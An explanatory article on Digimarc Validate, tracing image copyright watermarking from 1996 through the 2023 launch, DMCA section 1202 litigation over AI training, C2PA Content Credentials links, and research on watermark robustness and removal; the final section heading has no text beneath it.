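# Digimarc Validate: watermarks, copyright and consent to AI training

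## Marking images for copyright before 2023

Digimarc Validate is a commercial service that hides a machine-readable mark in pictures and other media so that owners can assert copyright, state terms of use and recognise copies. Digimarc, an Oregon company, launched it in September 2023, when artists and photographers were objecting to AI developers training on their work without a licence. The company had been selling hidden copyright marks to photographers since 1996, and by 1998 researchers had worked out much of what can go wrong with them.

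### How a picture loses its owner's name

AI models that generate or describe images learn from very large collections of captioned pictures. The builders of these collections scrape most of the pictures from the web, using a program that goes through pages, records each image's address and the text attached to it, and downloads the image. Nobody looks at most of the pictures or asks who took them. Software has to do any ownership check at this scale, using only the image file and the text around it.

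Some ownership information survives when images are scraped into datasets. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of a scraped dataset called CommonPool, estimated that about 122 million English samples, out of 12.8 billion samples in total, may contain a copyright notice or claim. The notices were in captions, in the images themselves and in the files' metadata, with very little overlap, so a dataset builder who searched only one of these places would miss most of the notices in the others. Marks within the image were especially hard to detect automatically, partly because older detection methods tended to flag any image containing text.

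A picture without a copyright notice is normally still in copyright, but a dataset builder who would have left it out or paid for it does not know whom to ask. A builder who would rather not know who owns it can truthfully say that the file did not contain an owner's name.

The simplest way for a photographer to keep her name with a picture is to use metadata, which is information stored in the file beside the picture, such as her name, the date and perhaps a licence. Metadata can hold whole sentences, but cropping or recompressing the file may remove it, depending on the program. Collomosse and Parsons (2024) reported in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* that all social media sites were then routinely stripping metadata from uploaded files, even the newer, signed kind. A screenshot of the picture does not copy its metadata.

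A digital watermark is a signal in an image's pixels, normally too faint to notice, that software called a detector can read. It often holds only a few hundred bits, because a longer message would be easier either to see or to destroy. So the lighthouse picture carries a number, and a separate database links that number to a name. A robust watermark stays readable after the resizing and recompression that come with an upload, and after cropping if enough of the picture is left.

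Its reliability is disputed. Collomosse and Parsons, both of Adobe, warn that a determined adversary can strip a watermark or copy it onto another picture. *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack, from the seventh bipartisan Senate Forum* (McCormack, 2023) lists "immutable" among the properties of a proper watermark and argues against building watermarks on open-source technology. Adobe gives away an open-source watermark and Digimarc sells a closed one, so neither is neutral, but "immutable" is hard to reconcile with the published research on removal that Collomosse and Parsons cite.

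A content fingerprint is a short code that software computes from what the lighthouse photograph looks like and stores in a database. When a copy is found online, the software computes its code and searches for the nearest match. Uploading the photograph cannot strip the fingerprint, because it isn't in the file, and a recompressed copy still yields nearly the same code. A tight crop may change the picture too much for a match. The search is also inexact, and somebody has to run it on every picture, because nothing in an image without a watermark indicates whether there is a fingerprint to look up. The methods work well together. Adobe's *Impact of applying Content Credentials* (2025) describes an application that gives one file signed metadata, an invisible watermark and a fingerprint.

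The signed metadata is called Content Credentials. It records an image's provenance in a format published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group. The information is held in a signed record called a manifest, which contains individual statements called assertions, such as who made the picture or how someone edited it. One assertion, a number computed from the exact pixels, is required and ties the manifest to that version of the image. If a manifest is separated from its file, it can be found again using a watermark or fingerprint called a soft binding.

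### Digimarc's first copyright business

Digimarc incorporated in January 1995. The next year its first major partner, Adobe, agreed to put its watermark into Photoshop 4.0. According to *Improved Water Marking*, an article in Pickerell's stock-photography newsletter (Pickerell, 1996), photographers paid $150 a year for an eight-digit number that they could embed in as many images as they liked. The software repeated the number throughout the picture so that a cropped section would still contain it. Anyone who opened a marked image in Photoshop saw a copyright symbol and could look up the owner in Digimarc's database. Tech Monitor reported that the lookup was free.

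Pickerell tried the watermark at its default strength. He could see no damage to the picture, and the reader found the mark over 90 percent of the time. He gave the same figure for pictures scanned from a printed page, although he also wrote that he had not yet been able to test print. He thought the copyright symbol would make it very difficult for a user to plead ignorance. That was a fair argument in 1996, because many of the people in a position to misuse a professional photograph worked in Photoshop, which checked for the mark automatically. A scraping program checks for the mark only if somebody programs it to.

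In a letter to Pickerell's newsletter, Martin Evening passed on the worries of British photographers' groups. He wanted a single open, not-for-profit register of creators, and disliked a system whose owner made its money by issuing the numbers. He pointed out that Photoshop users who saw no copyright symbol would assume the picture was unmarked, even if it carried a competitor's watermark. Another correspondent asked what would stop Digimarc from doubling or tripling the fee once it was the only clearing house. Hugh Mackworth, then Digimarc's chief executive, replied that the code had to be tiny to keep the picture clean, and that Digimarc would gladly connect its database to a broader registry if one appeared. The meaning of a watermark depended on Digimarc's records, even if the mark itself lasted as long as the picture. Mackworth said that if a subscriber cancelled and anyone had ever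 looked up the number, Digimarc would wait at least three years before giving it to someone else, or never reissue it if the creator asked.

The first version did not search for copies. "We're not a monitoring system," a Digimarc manager told Tech Monitor. Pickerell advised online catalogues to stay with visible watermarks until something could search the web for the hidden ones. Digimarc then built MarcSpider, which searched the web for marked images and sent subscribers reports of the websites where theirs appeared. Tech Monitor gave the price for individuals as $100 a year, including a database listing. By the time of Digimarc's stock-market debut in late 1999, Plotkin's *New Issue Digimarc Opens Strongly* put an annual subscription at $1,500. It also quoted a disclaimer from Digimarc's website that MarcSpider was unlikely to find all of a customer's images. The best search engines of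 the day covered only about 15 percent of the web.

Marking images for copyright attracted large customers but brought Digimarc little money. Digimarc's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1999), the draft prospectus for its share sale, names Getty, Time and National Geographic Television as customers, and records that the picture agency Corbis had marked more than a million images. According to the same document, 92 percent of Digimarc's $4.2 million revenue in the first nine months of 1999 came from a group of central banks that wanted to stop people from copying banknotes on home computers. Everything else, including copyright marking, brought in about $335,000.

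Digimarc nevertheless kept selling to photographers. In 2005 it claimed thousands of users and millions of marked images, in company text published by CreativePro as *Digimarc Enhances Protection of Digital Photographs and Images*. *Digimarc Adds Image Search, Watermarking* (2007) reported that the company had brought in BD-BrandProtect to crawl the web for marked images. The plug-in still came with Photoshop when Digimarc (2008) announced a version that better resisted resizing and compression. In 2010 the lowest price for web search fell from $499 to $99, according to Photography Bay (2010), which quoted a customer who had turned to watermarks because a screen grab was enough to lose his metadata. Digimarc (2014) extended the approach to e-books, using a different mark for each transaction and a crawler to look for leaked copies.

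Later sources largely concern people looking for the plug-in. A user of Adobe's forum complained in *Digimarc* (2018) that it had vanished from the filter menu after an update; the accepted fix was to copy the folder from the previous version of Photoshop. In *Digimarc Registration Included with Photoshop Subscription?* (2021), another user learned that the plug-in was free but the tracking service was not. By 2022, a share prospectus reproduced by CapEdge presented copyright detection as one of many uses for a platform that also dealt with barcode fraud and the labelling of plastics. The web address where Adobe once explained Digimarc's copyright protection now holds a general guide to plug-ins that doesn't mention the company. The old product seems to have declined without being discontinued, since Digimarc's undated *Help & Support* page still lists an images plug-in for "copyright assertion".

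### The 1998 tests

Most of the history above comes from Digimarc's own statements or from trade reporting. The best source for an outside test of the early watermark is *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1998). The three Cambridge computer scientists examined seven marking schemes for pictures and sound, including Digimarc's plug-in, PictureMarc 1.51. They tested whether changes too slight for a person to notice could stop a detector from reading the mark.

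Many marks survived any one ordinary operation, such as rotation, resizing or lossy compression, but failed when several mild distortions were combined. In one example, using a method from the electronics company NEC, the detector's score for a photograph of a Cambridge chapel dropped from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the detection threshold, although the picture looked much the same. The study concluded that most commercial schemes were unacceptably easy to break.

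PictureMarc's marks failed too, and the program's controls on who could write a mark were so poor that an outsider could impersonate a subscriber or replace the owner's mark with a different one. The poor controls are arguably the worse fault in a copyright system, because a false mark attributes the picture to the wrong owner rather than just leaving it anonymous, as a missing mark would.

These results are about software from the 1990s and do not measure what Digimarc or anyone else sells now. Even then, it was hard to get a rough idea of how the various systems performed, so *Evaluation of copyright marking systems* (Petitcolas and Anderson, 1999) proposed a common benchmark. But some of the 1998 findings do not depend on how good a particular watermark is.

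With many watermarking schemes, marks combine like numbers in a sum, so the result is the same whichever was added first. If a picture contains two people's marks, the pixels alone cannot show who marked it first. Petitcolas and colleagues concluded that marking has to be part of a larger system with dated registration. Even that only establishes who registered first, which is good evidence of authorship but does not prove it.

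A crawler searching for marked copies can check only the pictures it manages to download. According to the study, much piracy at the time went through small paid services, where the crawler would have had to buy each picture before examining it. A mark meant as public notice also needs a detector that anyone can run, including people who want to defeat the mark. Without tamper-resistant hardware, the alternative described in the study was a central service for reading marks, which would make everyone depend on its operator.

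They ended by suggesting that the real problem was "not so much inserting the marks as recognising them afterwards". This was a technical call for better detectors. McCormack made the same point in commercial terms to US senators in 2023, when he said that a watermark nobody detects has no value.

### Why copyright marks became saleable again

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, were trained on scraped pictures. In February 2023 Getty Images, a Digimarc customer from the 1990s, sued Stable Diffusion's developer, Stability AI, in Delaware, accusing it of copying more than 12 million Getty photographs. The dispute has kept up demand for a way to distinguish protected works from others. The European Commission's *EUIPO Releases Comprehensive Study on Generative AI and Copyright Implications* (2025) still described a need for clear methods to do this.

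MarcSpider would have been little use against this sort of copying, because it looked for pictures republished on the web, and a developer can train on a photograph without republishing it. A mark can affect training only if it reaches the developer before training starts and the developer runs the detector. McCormack accordingly pitched machine-readable copyright information to the senators as a way to help ensure that creators' work was not "inadvertently" used to train models without their knowledge, consent and compensation. That promise covers only developers who would respect a notice if they saw one. Digimarc had put its new copyright service on the market two months earlier, on 19 September 2023.

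## The 2023 launch and its copyright claim

Digimarc was already using the name Validate for checking that physical products are genuine. Digimarc (2023) extended the name to pictures and other digital media in its launch announcement, and it has kept both uses. A year later, it released a Validate phone app for inspectors looking for counterfeit goods (Digimarc, 2024).

The copyright service has two parts. Image owners pay for a web tool that adds a watermark before they publish, which Digimarc likened to putting a machine-readable "©" on the image. AI developers can choose to buy separate software that detects the watermark, so that they can leave the image out of their training data. Digimarc told developers that the software would spare them "the certainty of costly legal battles" and help them avoid model collapse, the loss of quality that can follow when models train on other models'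 output. The company mentioned a growing number of partners for the detector, including "machine learning systems", but named none of them.

### What a subscriber got

The launch version worked only on still images. In its *Validate FAQs* (2023), Digimarc listed JPEG, PNG, TIFF, WebP and BMP files and told customers to "stay tuned" for audio and video. It had no plans to update the old Photoshop plug-in.

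Prices started at $399 a month. Digimarc's price list shows that this covered 500 images a year and that $599 a month covered 2,000. With the discount for paying annually, the first plan cost $8 an image and the second $3. The 1996 service had cost $150 a year for unlimited images. Digimarc said that Validate was for individual creators as well as companies, but few freelance photographers could justify $4,000 a year for 500 pictures.

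The allowance also covered fewer pictures than it seemed to. Digimarc advised customers to mark every size of a picture separately, since some platforms resize or crop uploads, and each marked version counted towards the limit. The advice is sensible, but odd from a company that promotes its watermark as able to survive resizing and cropping.

According to the user guide that Digimarc (2023) issued eight days before the launch, the watermark contained a creator ID, a number that Digimarc assigns to the customer. The customer could add a transaction ID, any number up to about 4.3 billion, and use a different one for each client or sales channel so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. The detector also reported whether the picture was "copy protected" and "restricted", but both answers were always yes for a picture with a Digimarc mark, so a developer could learn from them only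 that the mark was there. The guide describes no field for the owner's name, licence terms or permission to train a model.

Matching the number to a name therefore still required Digimarc's records, as it had in 1996. On its product page, Digimarc called itself "the world's watermark issuance authority" and promised a registry for commercial users in early 2024.

Some of the design addresses the 1998 research. The Validate tool will not mark a picture that already has a Digimarc watermark, so a thief cannot use it to put a second name on someone else's marked photograph, but could still use a different tool. The customer sets the mark's "durability" on a scale from 1 to 16, and a more durable mark is easier to read but may also be easier to see.

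### Reception

The launch got little attention. In *Digimarc adds copyright information to digital data*, an article for The Verge, David pointed out that AI companies would have to "buy into" Digimarc's detector to keep marked work out of their training data. She wrote that the idea sounded great on paper but would work only if developers actively avoided copyrighted material, which they had not promised to do. Even without developers' cooperation, she noted, a record of ownership could help creators show that a developer had infringed intentionally.

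David also wrote that Validate lets users put ownership information "in the metadata". Digimarc rejects this description, because customers were paying for a mark that stays in the picture after the metadata is gone.

In the photographic trade, The Dead Pixels Society's *Digimarc announces Digimarc Validate to safeguard images from AI encroachment* mostly reprinted the company's announcement. Public responses from photographers, artists' groups and AI developers are hard to find. Most of them had nothing yet to respond to in September 2023, because the service was new, expensive and useful against training only if developers took part. Lack of interest may also explain the shortage of responses.

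### McCormack's case to the Senate

On 21 November 2023 Riley McCormack, then Digimarc's chief executive, addressed a group of US senators who were holding a series of forums on AI. In his written statement, *The need for standardization and ubiquity in the use of digital watermarks* (McCormack, 2023), he set out five properties that a trustworthy watermark needs:

- Covert and machine-readable: software can read the mark, and people normally cannot see or hear it.
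- Immutable: nobody can change the information once it is in the work.
- Ubiquitous: the mark covers the whole work, which makes it harder to damage or cut out.
- Redundant: a detector can still read the mark after the work has suffered heavy damage.
- Secure: the information is encrypted, and the maker has not used open-source technology.

McCormack wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to define what counts as a watermark and everyone to follow that definition. There is a good argument for a standard, because companies were using the word for very different things. But his five properties read like a description of Digimarc's own product.

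The more persuasive part of his statement is his argument that an undetected watermark has no value because "for any form of communication to have value, the message must be received". He doubted that every AI company, social network and website would ever adopt detection voluntarily. He thought a patchy system might even be worse than none, because people would trust it where they shouldn't. He proposed putting the software on devices. All digital content is made and viewed on some device, so manufacturers could add embedding and detection to a routine software update and reach billions of phones, computers and televisions "within a matter of weeks". The device would read the mark and notify the viewer whenever a marked picture appeared in an app or browser.

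This would help a lot with checking whether a news photograph is real, but much less with keeping a photographer's work out of a training set against her wishes. A scraping program downloads pictures without displaying them to anyone, and runs on machines the developer controls. McCormack included servers in his list of devices, but a developer could leave the detector off, or read the marks and train on the pictures anyway.

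In January 2024 Digimarc offered its embedding and detection tools free to device manufacturers, chip manufacturers and content creation platforms. This removed one obstacle to McCormack's plan. Under the launch terms, customers who cancelled their subscriptions could no longer use Validate to read the marks, even on their own pictures. The offer did not mention developers collecting training data, so it covered them only if they also belonged to one of the listed groups. Digimarc named no company that had accepted.

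### What section 1202 requires

The law might give developers a reason to look for the mark if they would not do so voluntarily. Digimarc's legal claim rests on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law. The section protects copyright management information, which includes the names of authors and owners, the titles of works, and identifying numbers or links that refer to such information. A Validate watermark contains an identifying number, so it probably qualifies. The definition expressly includes information in digital form, which weakens a defendant's possible objection that the number is meaningless to a person without Digimarc's software.

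Section 1202(b) forbids people to intentionally remove or alter this information without permission, or to distribute copies of a work when they know that someone has removed the information. In either case, the owner must also show that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement. A person therefore doesn't violate the section by accidentally losing a photographer's name, or by deliberately deleting it with no reason to expect that this will help anyone infringe.

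If an owner can prove all this, a court can award her between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation under section 1203, even if she doesn't prove a financial loss. To bring an ordinary infringement suit, by contrast, the owner of a US work must first register it with the Copyright Office, and she can generally get statutory damages and lawyers' fees only if she registered before the infringement began. A photographer who posts hundreds of pictures a year may well have registered none of them.

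John Tehranian, a founding partner of the law firm One LLP, made this argument in Digimarc's launch announcement. He said a section 1202(b) claim offers separate remedies "without requiring a registration". He added that an owner might recover damages and fees before any infringement had occurred, and that the claim could weaken a defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Tehranian called the claim "potential". Digimarc was less cautious in a product overview, writing that under section 1202 "the rights of owners of watermarked assets are protected". At the end of its main product page, the company notes that it is not a law firm.

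Tehranian is right that registration matters less here, but his point about fair use is weaker. Fair use is a defence to infringement, and removing an author's name is a separate wrong, but fair use may still defeat the claim because the owner has to connect the removal to an infringement. If a court decides that training on the work was fair use, there may be no infringement for the removal to enable or conceal. Judge Vince Chhabria reasoned this way in June 2025, when he ruled for Meta on a section 1202 claim by a group of authors after finding that its training on their books was fair use.

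### Why a hidden mark fits the law badly

A developer might scrape a photograph that carries a Validate watermark and train a model on it. If the watermark works as Digimarc promises, it is still in the developer's copy, and nobody has removed it. The owner may have a good infringement claim, but ignoring a notice does not by itself violate section 1202(b).

Suppose the developer shrinks the picture to a standard size for training, and this destroys the mark. The owner can say that the information is gone, but she would still have to prove that the developer destroyed it intentionally, and developers resize pictures for reasons unrelated to copyright. She would also be arguing that routine processing erased a mark that Digimarc sold to her as immutable. The law therefore fits fragile metadata better than a robust watermark, because a robust watermark is removed less often and its owner has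 fewer removals to sue over.

The knowledge requirement is harder to meet. Anyone can see a copyright notice printed across a photograph, but a developer without Digimarc's detector can truthfully say it did not know the picture contained a watermark, and it is hard to remove something intentionally without knowing it exists. An owner might answer that developers know such marks are common and chose not to look. She could also write to tell the developer which of her pictures are marked. Digimarc told customers that Validate makes it easier to give notice to people who use their images, and such a letter would be much better evidence of knowledge than the watermark alone.

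Digimarc sold the detector as protection against lawsuits, and it might protect a developer who really would exclude every marked picture. But a developer who runs the detector and then trains on the marked pictures anyway has created a record of what it knew. Under section 1202(b), developers may therefore be safer not running the detector.

The claim is strongest against somebody who uses a tool made to strip watermarks, since few people would do that without knowing about the mark. In the more common case, the watermark is probably more useful as evidence in an ordinary infringement suit. If the developer has to hand over its dataset, the owner can search it for her number, and a transaction ID might show which published copy the developer took. But she would still need a registration to bring that suit.

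### How AI developers have fared under section 1202

The leading cases concern text and computer code. Some copyright owners allege that the model reproduces their work without their names, and others allege that the developer removed their names while preparing the training data.

*Doe v. GitHub* is the main appeal decision on outputs. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, a site for sharing code, along with Microsoft and OpenAI. They alleged that the coding assistants Copilot and Codex could reproduce their code without the attribution that their licences require. *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) explains that the trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the section 1202(b) claims because he required the work missing its copyright information to be identical to the original. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and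 other western states, upheld the dismissal. Miller (2026) wrote for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the programmers had shown enough risk of injury to sue, but that the assistants create new works that never contained the information and do not "remove or alter" anything from an existing copy.

By the same reasoning, an image generator that produced an unmarked picture closely resembling a watermarked photograph would not have removed a watermark, because the picture would be a new file. The judges held that the programmers had forfeited their argument that the defendants broke the law at the input stage, so the ruling leaves that question open. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, described the suit as an attempt to stretch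 a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

In *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, filed in February 2024, the news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet alleged that OpenAI had removed authors' names, titles and other copyright details from thousands of articles before training ChatGPT on them. A judge in New York dismissed the case that November because the publishers had not shown a concrete injury, which anyone suing in a US federal court must do. On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, revived the case by two votes to one.

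*US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Judge Richard Wesley's majority opinion rested on how OpenAI had allegedly removed the details. Its software extracted the text of each article, which involved making an unauthorised copy, an injury courts have long recognised. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same alleged harm if the details had stayed attached. The majority left "for another day" whether removing the details is an injury in itself. That question matters for Tehranian's suggestion that an owner could recover damages before any infringement, because she might have no other injury to claim.

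The publishers have so far won only the right to continue. Raw Story (2026) acknowledged in its own report that the court did not rule on the merits. The court told the trial judge to let the publishers amend their complaint, and they will still have to prove intent and knowledge.

The Intercept, another news site, got past this stage much sooner. In November 2024, the month Raw Story lost, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same New York court let The Intercept's removal claim against OpenAI proceed. He dismissed its claim that OpenAI had distributed articles without their copyright information, and all its claims against Microsoft. The case was still pending in September 2026, when the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI (Hurowitz, 2026, *Trump Admin Tells Court*). The department argued that AI training is fair use (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers'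 copyright fight*). If the court agrees, OpenAI will probably use Judge Chhabria's reasoning against the removal claim too.

Visual artists have made less progress. In August 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action by a 3D artist who accused Meta of removing copyright information from art used in training. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reported that the judge gave the artist a chance to fix the complaint. Getty's suit against Stability AI involves watermarks, but visible ones. Getty complained that the model was putting garbled versions of its mark on generated pictures.

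No AI case appears to have depended on a hidden watermark. The news publishers and programmers sued over bylines, titles and licence notices, which anybody could read. Text extraction discards a byline because it sits outside the article's text, whereas a watermark is part of the pixels that the developer of an image model wants to keep. A Validate customer relying on the *Raw Story* decision would have to persuade a court that a developer had intentionally removed a mark it could not see while leaving the rest of the picture intact.

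## The 2024 link to Content Credentials

In 2023 a Validate watermark led only to Digimarc's own records. Over the next year Digimarc helped develop a standard way for other companies' software to use a watermark to find a signed C2PA manifest, and built it into Validate. A manifest can hold the name, date and editing history that are too large to fit in a watermark.

But platforms that strip metadata also remove manifests, so a photograph could lose its signed history as soon as its owner posted it. Digimarc's *C2PA and Digital Watermarks* (12 February 2024) pointed out that a thief can also remove a manifest with a simple online tool.

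By then Digimarc and Adobe were co-chairing a new C2PA group on watermarks. Version 2.0 of the standard already let a manifest record that somebody had added a watermark, and version 2.1 added a way to use the watermark to recover a lost manifest. Digimarc's *C2PA 2.1* (2024), published on 27 August, described the main parts: entries in the manifest that record the watermark and the method used, a public list of methods, and a standard web interface for retrieving manifests.

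C2PA dates Validate's entry in the list to 17 May 2024, the same day as two versions of TrustMark, Adobe's open-source watermark. On 8 October Digimarc (2024) announced the release of what it called the first implementation of a watermark "approved for use" in version 2.1. The approval was a place on the list, which developers request from C2PA. Each entry contains a name, the types of media covered, a contact and a link. The listing gives Validate's watermark a standard name, but it includes no test results and so isn't evidence of how well the watermark works.

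By the end of February 2026, the list had 28 entries, 18 of them watermarks that work on images. The standard doesn't make these interchangeable, so software still needs Digimarc's detector to read Digimarc's mark and Adobe's to read TrustMark.

### One photograph from signing to recovery

Some Leica and Nikon cameras support C2PA. When a photographer takes a picture with one, the camera writes a manifest and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can later check the signature, which proves that the holder of that key signed the manifest and that nobody has changed it since, but the statements in the manifest could still be false.

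She then runs the picture through Validate, which alters the pixels to carry an identifier. This identifier must be unique to the picture because it now has to lead to that picture's manifest. The creator ID from 2023 is the same in all her pictures, so it can't do this. On its own, the watermark shows only that somebody used the embedding software on the picture.

Adding the watermark also changes the exact pixels that the camera's manifest was tied to, so she has to sign the picture again with another manifest. This contains the soft binding assertion, which records the name of Digimarc's method and the identifier embedded in the pixels. The assertion proves that the signer linked that identifier to that manifest. A copy of the manifest goes into an online repository, which might belong to Digimarc, a news organisation or her employer. Storing the manifest keeps it available but doesn't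 make its claims more reliable, since a thief may be able to store one too.

When someone posts an image on X, the example Digimarc used in August 2024, the platform strips the image's Content Credentials manifest. Viewers then cannot tell whether the image ever had one, because authentic and deceptive images both appear without a manifest.

One viewer's browser extension runs Digimarc's detector and reads the identifier. If the reading is correct, somebody either marked this picture or copied the mark onto it from another one.

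The extension sends the identifier and the name of the method to a repository. Under the interface C2PA specifies, the repository returns a list of matching manifests, and the extension downloads the one it needs. A match proves that the repository holds a manifest under that identifier. The interface standardises the request but not where to send it. C2PA's list has an optional field for directing software to a lookup service, but none of the 28 entries used it. A browser maker would have to decide which repositories to try.

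The extension then checks the manifest's signature and whether the manifest belongs to this picture. If X has recompressed the photograph, a check for exactly matching pixels will fail even if nobody has tampered with it. C2PA suggests a looser check that compares a fingerprint of the original, stored in the manifest, with a fingerprint of the picture on the screen. This detects a watermark that someone has moved from one picture to another. But the check is optional, and without it a viewer could see the lighthouse's manifest attached to a picture of something else.

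### What a recovered manifest proves

In Digimarc's example, a viewer called Jane wonders whether a reporter's picture on X is legitimate, recovers its manifest and "is reassured". She should be reassured only if she trusts whoever signed the manifest. A recovered manifest shows who signed a claim about a picture, but it doesn't show who owns the copyright. The signer may be a photographer who has sold her rights or whose employer owned them from the start, or a thief who signed a stolen picture with his own key.

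The system works best against a thief who replaces the photographer's manifest with his own but leaves her watermark, because software that looks up the watermark will find her manifest and show the conflict. If he also replaces her watermark with his own and registers a manifest for it, the technical checks can all succeed. C2PA discusses this attack and answers that the viewer will notice the wrong person's signature, but this only works if the viewer knows whose signature to expect.

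A manifest can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and gave each a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. They then signed the images with manifests that described only an edit in a photo program and omitted the field for AI origin, which C2PA's rules allow. The manifests were valid and the watermarks readable, but the two contradicted each other, which the researchers call an "Integrity Clash".

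The researchers submitted one of these images to Content Credentials Verify, a public website for checking manifests. The site displayed it as edited by a person and did not mention AI. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. A commercially trusted certificate would have avoided that warning.

To fix this, the researchers propose that software compare the manifest with the watermark. This method sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, but the researchers had made the images themselves and knew which watermark to look for, so the result mainly shows that the watermark stayed readable. More worryingly, they knew of no working system that makes the comparison. This could also help the careless thief, because software that finds his valid manifest on the lighthouse picture may never look for the photographer's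 watermark.

### Tracing copies

Digimarc also sells its watermark as a way to trace copies. The simplest kind of tracing is recognising a marked picture that somebody has already found, which Validate does through its website and a Chrome extension. Digimarc recommends the extension for finding infringing uses on suspicious websites, but the owner has to visit those websites herself.

Finding unknown copies of a work requires a crawler. Digimarc's *How To Use the Crawl Reports* (2022) describes one that the company's partner PhishLabs ran for enterprise customers of an earlier image service. It could typically read static public pages, but not password-protected sites or ones that depend on JavaScript, and some websites blocked it. Digimarc's help pages later listed crawl reports under Validate. Digimarc's *Your Digital Assets Are At Risk*, which was online in January 2026, listed web search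 as part of the subscription but didn't state how much of the web the search covered.

Identifying the source of a leak requires a different mark in every copy, which Validate's transaction IDs provide. EUIPO, the EU's intellectual property office, calls this a "User-ID" watermark, as opposed to an "Owner-ID" watermark, which carries information about the copyright holder. In an example from Validate's 2023 user guide, a customer who uploads two pictures and asks for three copies of each gets eight files, numbered 1000 to 1007. The customer can download a table of the numbers but has to record separately who received which file. Even with that record, a match shows only whose copy leaked, not who leaked it, since the copy may have been stolen.

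Digimarc sells more complete tracing services separately. Digimarc's *Trace Leaked Media Assets To Their Source* describes a leak detection product that can store the recipient's details alongside the mark, so the customer can upload a leaked file and see who received it. In January 2026, Digimarc (2026) announced that an unnamed technology company was using its marks to trace screenshots and photographs of screens back to the source. A separate piracy service uses other companies' tools to look for marked copies online. On its product page in December 2026, Digimarc offered leak detection and piracy prevention as additions to the C2PA service.

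### How well the watermark survives

The link to Content Credentials works only if the detector can read the watermark. In August 2024 Digimarc promised that Content Credentials linked to its watermark would resist "common modifications such as cropping, rotation, resizing". By December 2026 it was promising links that "survive all common modifications". It gave no test figures with either claim.

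Digimarc's older advice to customers was more specific and more modest. In a 2014 guide to an earlier image product, Digimarc wrote that its better watermark for colour pictures typically survived shrinking to 25 percent of the original size, and often further. Cropping to less than 256 by 256 pixels could destroy it. The effect of compression was hard to predict, because one picture's mark might survive a twentyfold reduction in file size while another's failed beyond tenfold. A customer later found that marks had vanished from smaller versions of his pictures, some of which had gone from 4,000 pixels wide to 800, or 20 percent. Digimarc (2016) replied that it had tested the watermark between 60 and 200 percent of the original size.

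Validate's watermark may be tougher than these earlier ones, although its 2023 guide still recommends pictures larger than 256 by 256 pixels. The figures matter because developers often shrink pictures before training. Reducing a 4,000-pixel-wide photograph to 512 pixels would leave about 13 percent of its width, roughly half the minimum Digimarc gave for the better of its old watermarks.

Research on comparable watermarks suggests that they can survive ordinary handling well. Nemecek and colleagues tested Pixel Seal, Meta's 256-bit watermark, on images that they compressed, cropped by 10 percent or altered to imitate a screenshot shared on social media. Even in the worst case, the detector recovered 90 percent of the bits, and the researchers required only 75 percent to count the mark as present. These changes were fairly mild, though, and the screenshot test shrank the images only to three-quarters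 of their size.

Deliberate removal is a bigger problem. Nemecek and colleagues describe the winning entry in a 2024 watermark-removal competition, which used a generative model to recreate images without their watermarks while keeping the quality high. They also cite a mathematical proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks, and attacks that transfer a watermark from one image to another. None of this work tested Validate, although the proof is not specific to any one product.

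A detector can also find a watermark in an image that has none. For example, a hypothetical detector that makes this mistake with one unmarked image in a million would wrongly flag 5,000 images if a developer ran it on five billion unmarked ones. Leaving those 5,000 out of a training set would have little effect. But if the collection also contained 5,000 marked images and the detector found them all, half of its detections would be wrong, and an owner who treated each one as proof of copying would make thousands of false accusations.

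Looking up the manifest should catch many of these errors, since a false reading may produce a number that nobody has registered. Comparing fingerprints should catch more. Pixel Seal produced no false detections on 500 unmarked images, but that sample is far too small to detect an error rate of one in a million.

Fingerprints and watermark detectors both make errors, and C2PA's recovery process uses fingerprints to check whether a watermark is on the right picture. Digimarc's *Prevent Content Misuse and Generate New Revenues by Identifying License Infringers*, however, dismisses fingerprints as "notoriously error prone".

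### Digimarc's closed system and Adobe's open one

Adobe publishes the software for TrustMark, so anyone can add or read the mark without a subscription. C2PA lists three versions of TrustMark, all for still images, whereas it lists Digimarc's watermark for images, audio, video and text.

The case for secrecy is that open software makes attacks easier. An attacker who has the detector can keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark, and one who has the embedding software can try to write someone else's identifier. The removal and transplant attacks that Nemecek and colleagues cite targeted open-source tools. That is some evidence for Digimarc's position, but researchers also attack open tools because they can obtain them. A closed watermark may have fewer known weaknesses only because fewer outsiders have tested it.

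Closed code also doesn't stop attackers from using a public detector, a problem Petitcolas and colleagues saw in 1998. Cryptographers usually publish their methods and keep only a key secret, but this is harder with a watermark that everybody is supposed to read, because every detector needs the key.

Because TrustMark is open, a developer can add its detector to a scraping program for free and without negotiating a contract, and independent researchers can measure how often it fails. The marks would also stay readable if Adobe abandoned the project, whereas customers who cancelled Validate lost access under its 2023 terms. TrustMark still depends on somebody keeping the manifest repository online, because its identifier, like Digimarc's, is meaningless without a manifest to look up.

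Secrecy probably makes more sense for tracing leaks, since only the owner needs to read the mark. But AI developers who would respect a copyright notice need a detector that is cheap and easy to run on billions of pictures.

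## Training preferences and who obeys them, 2024 to 2026

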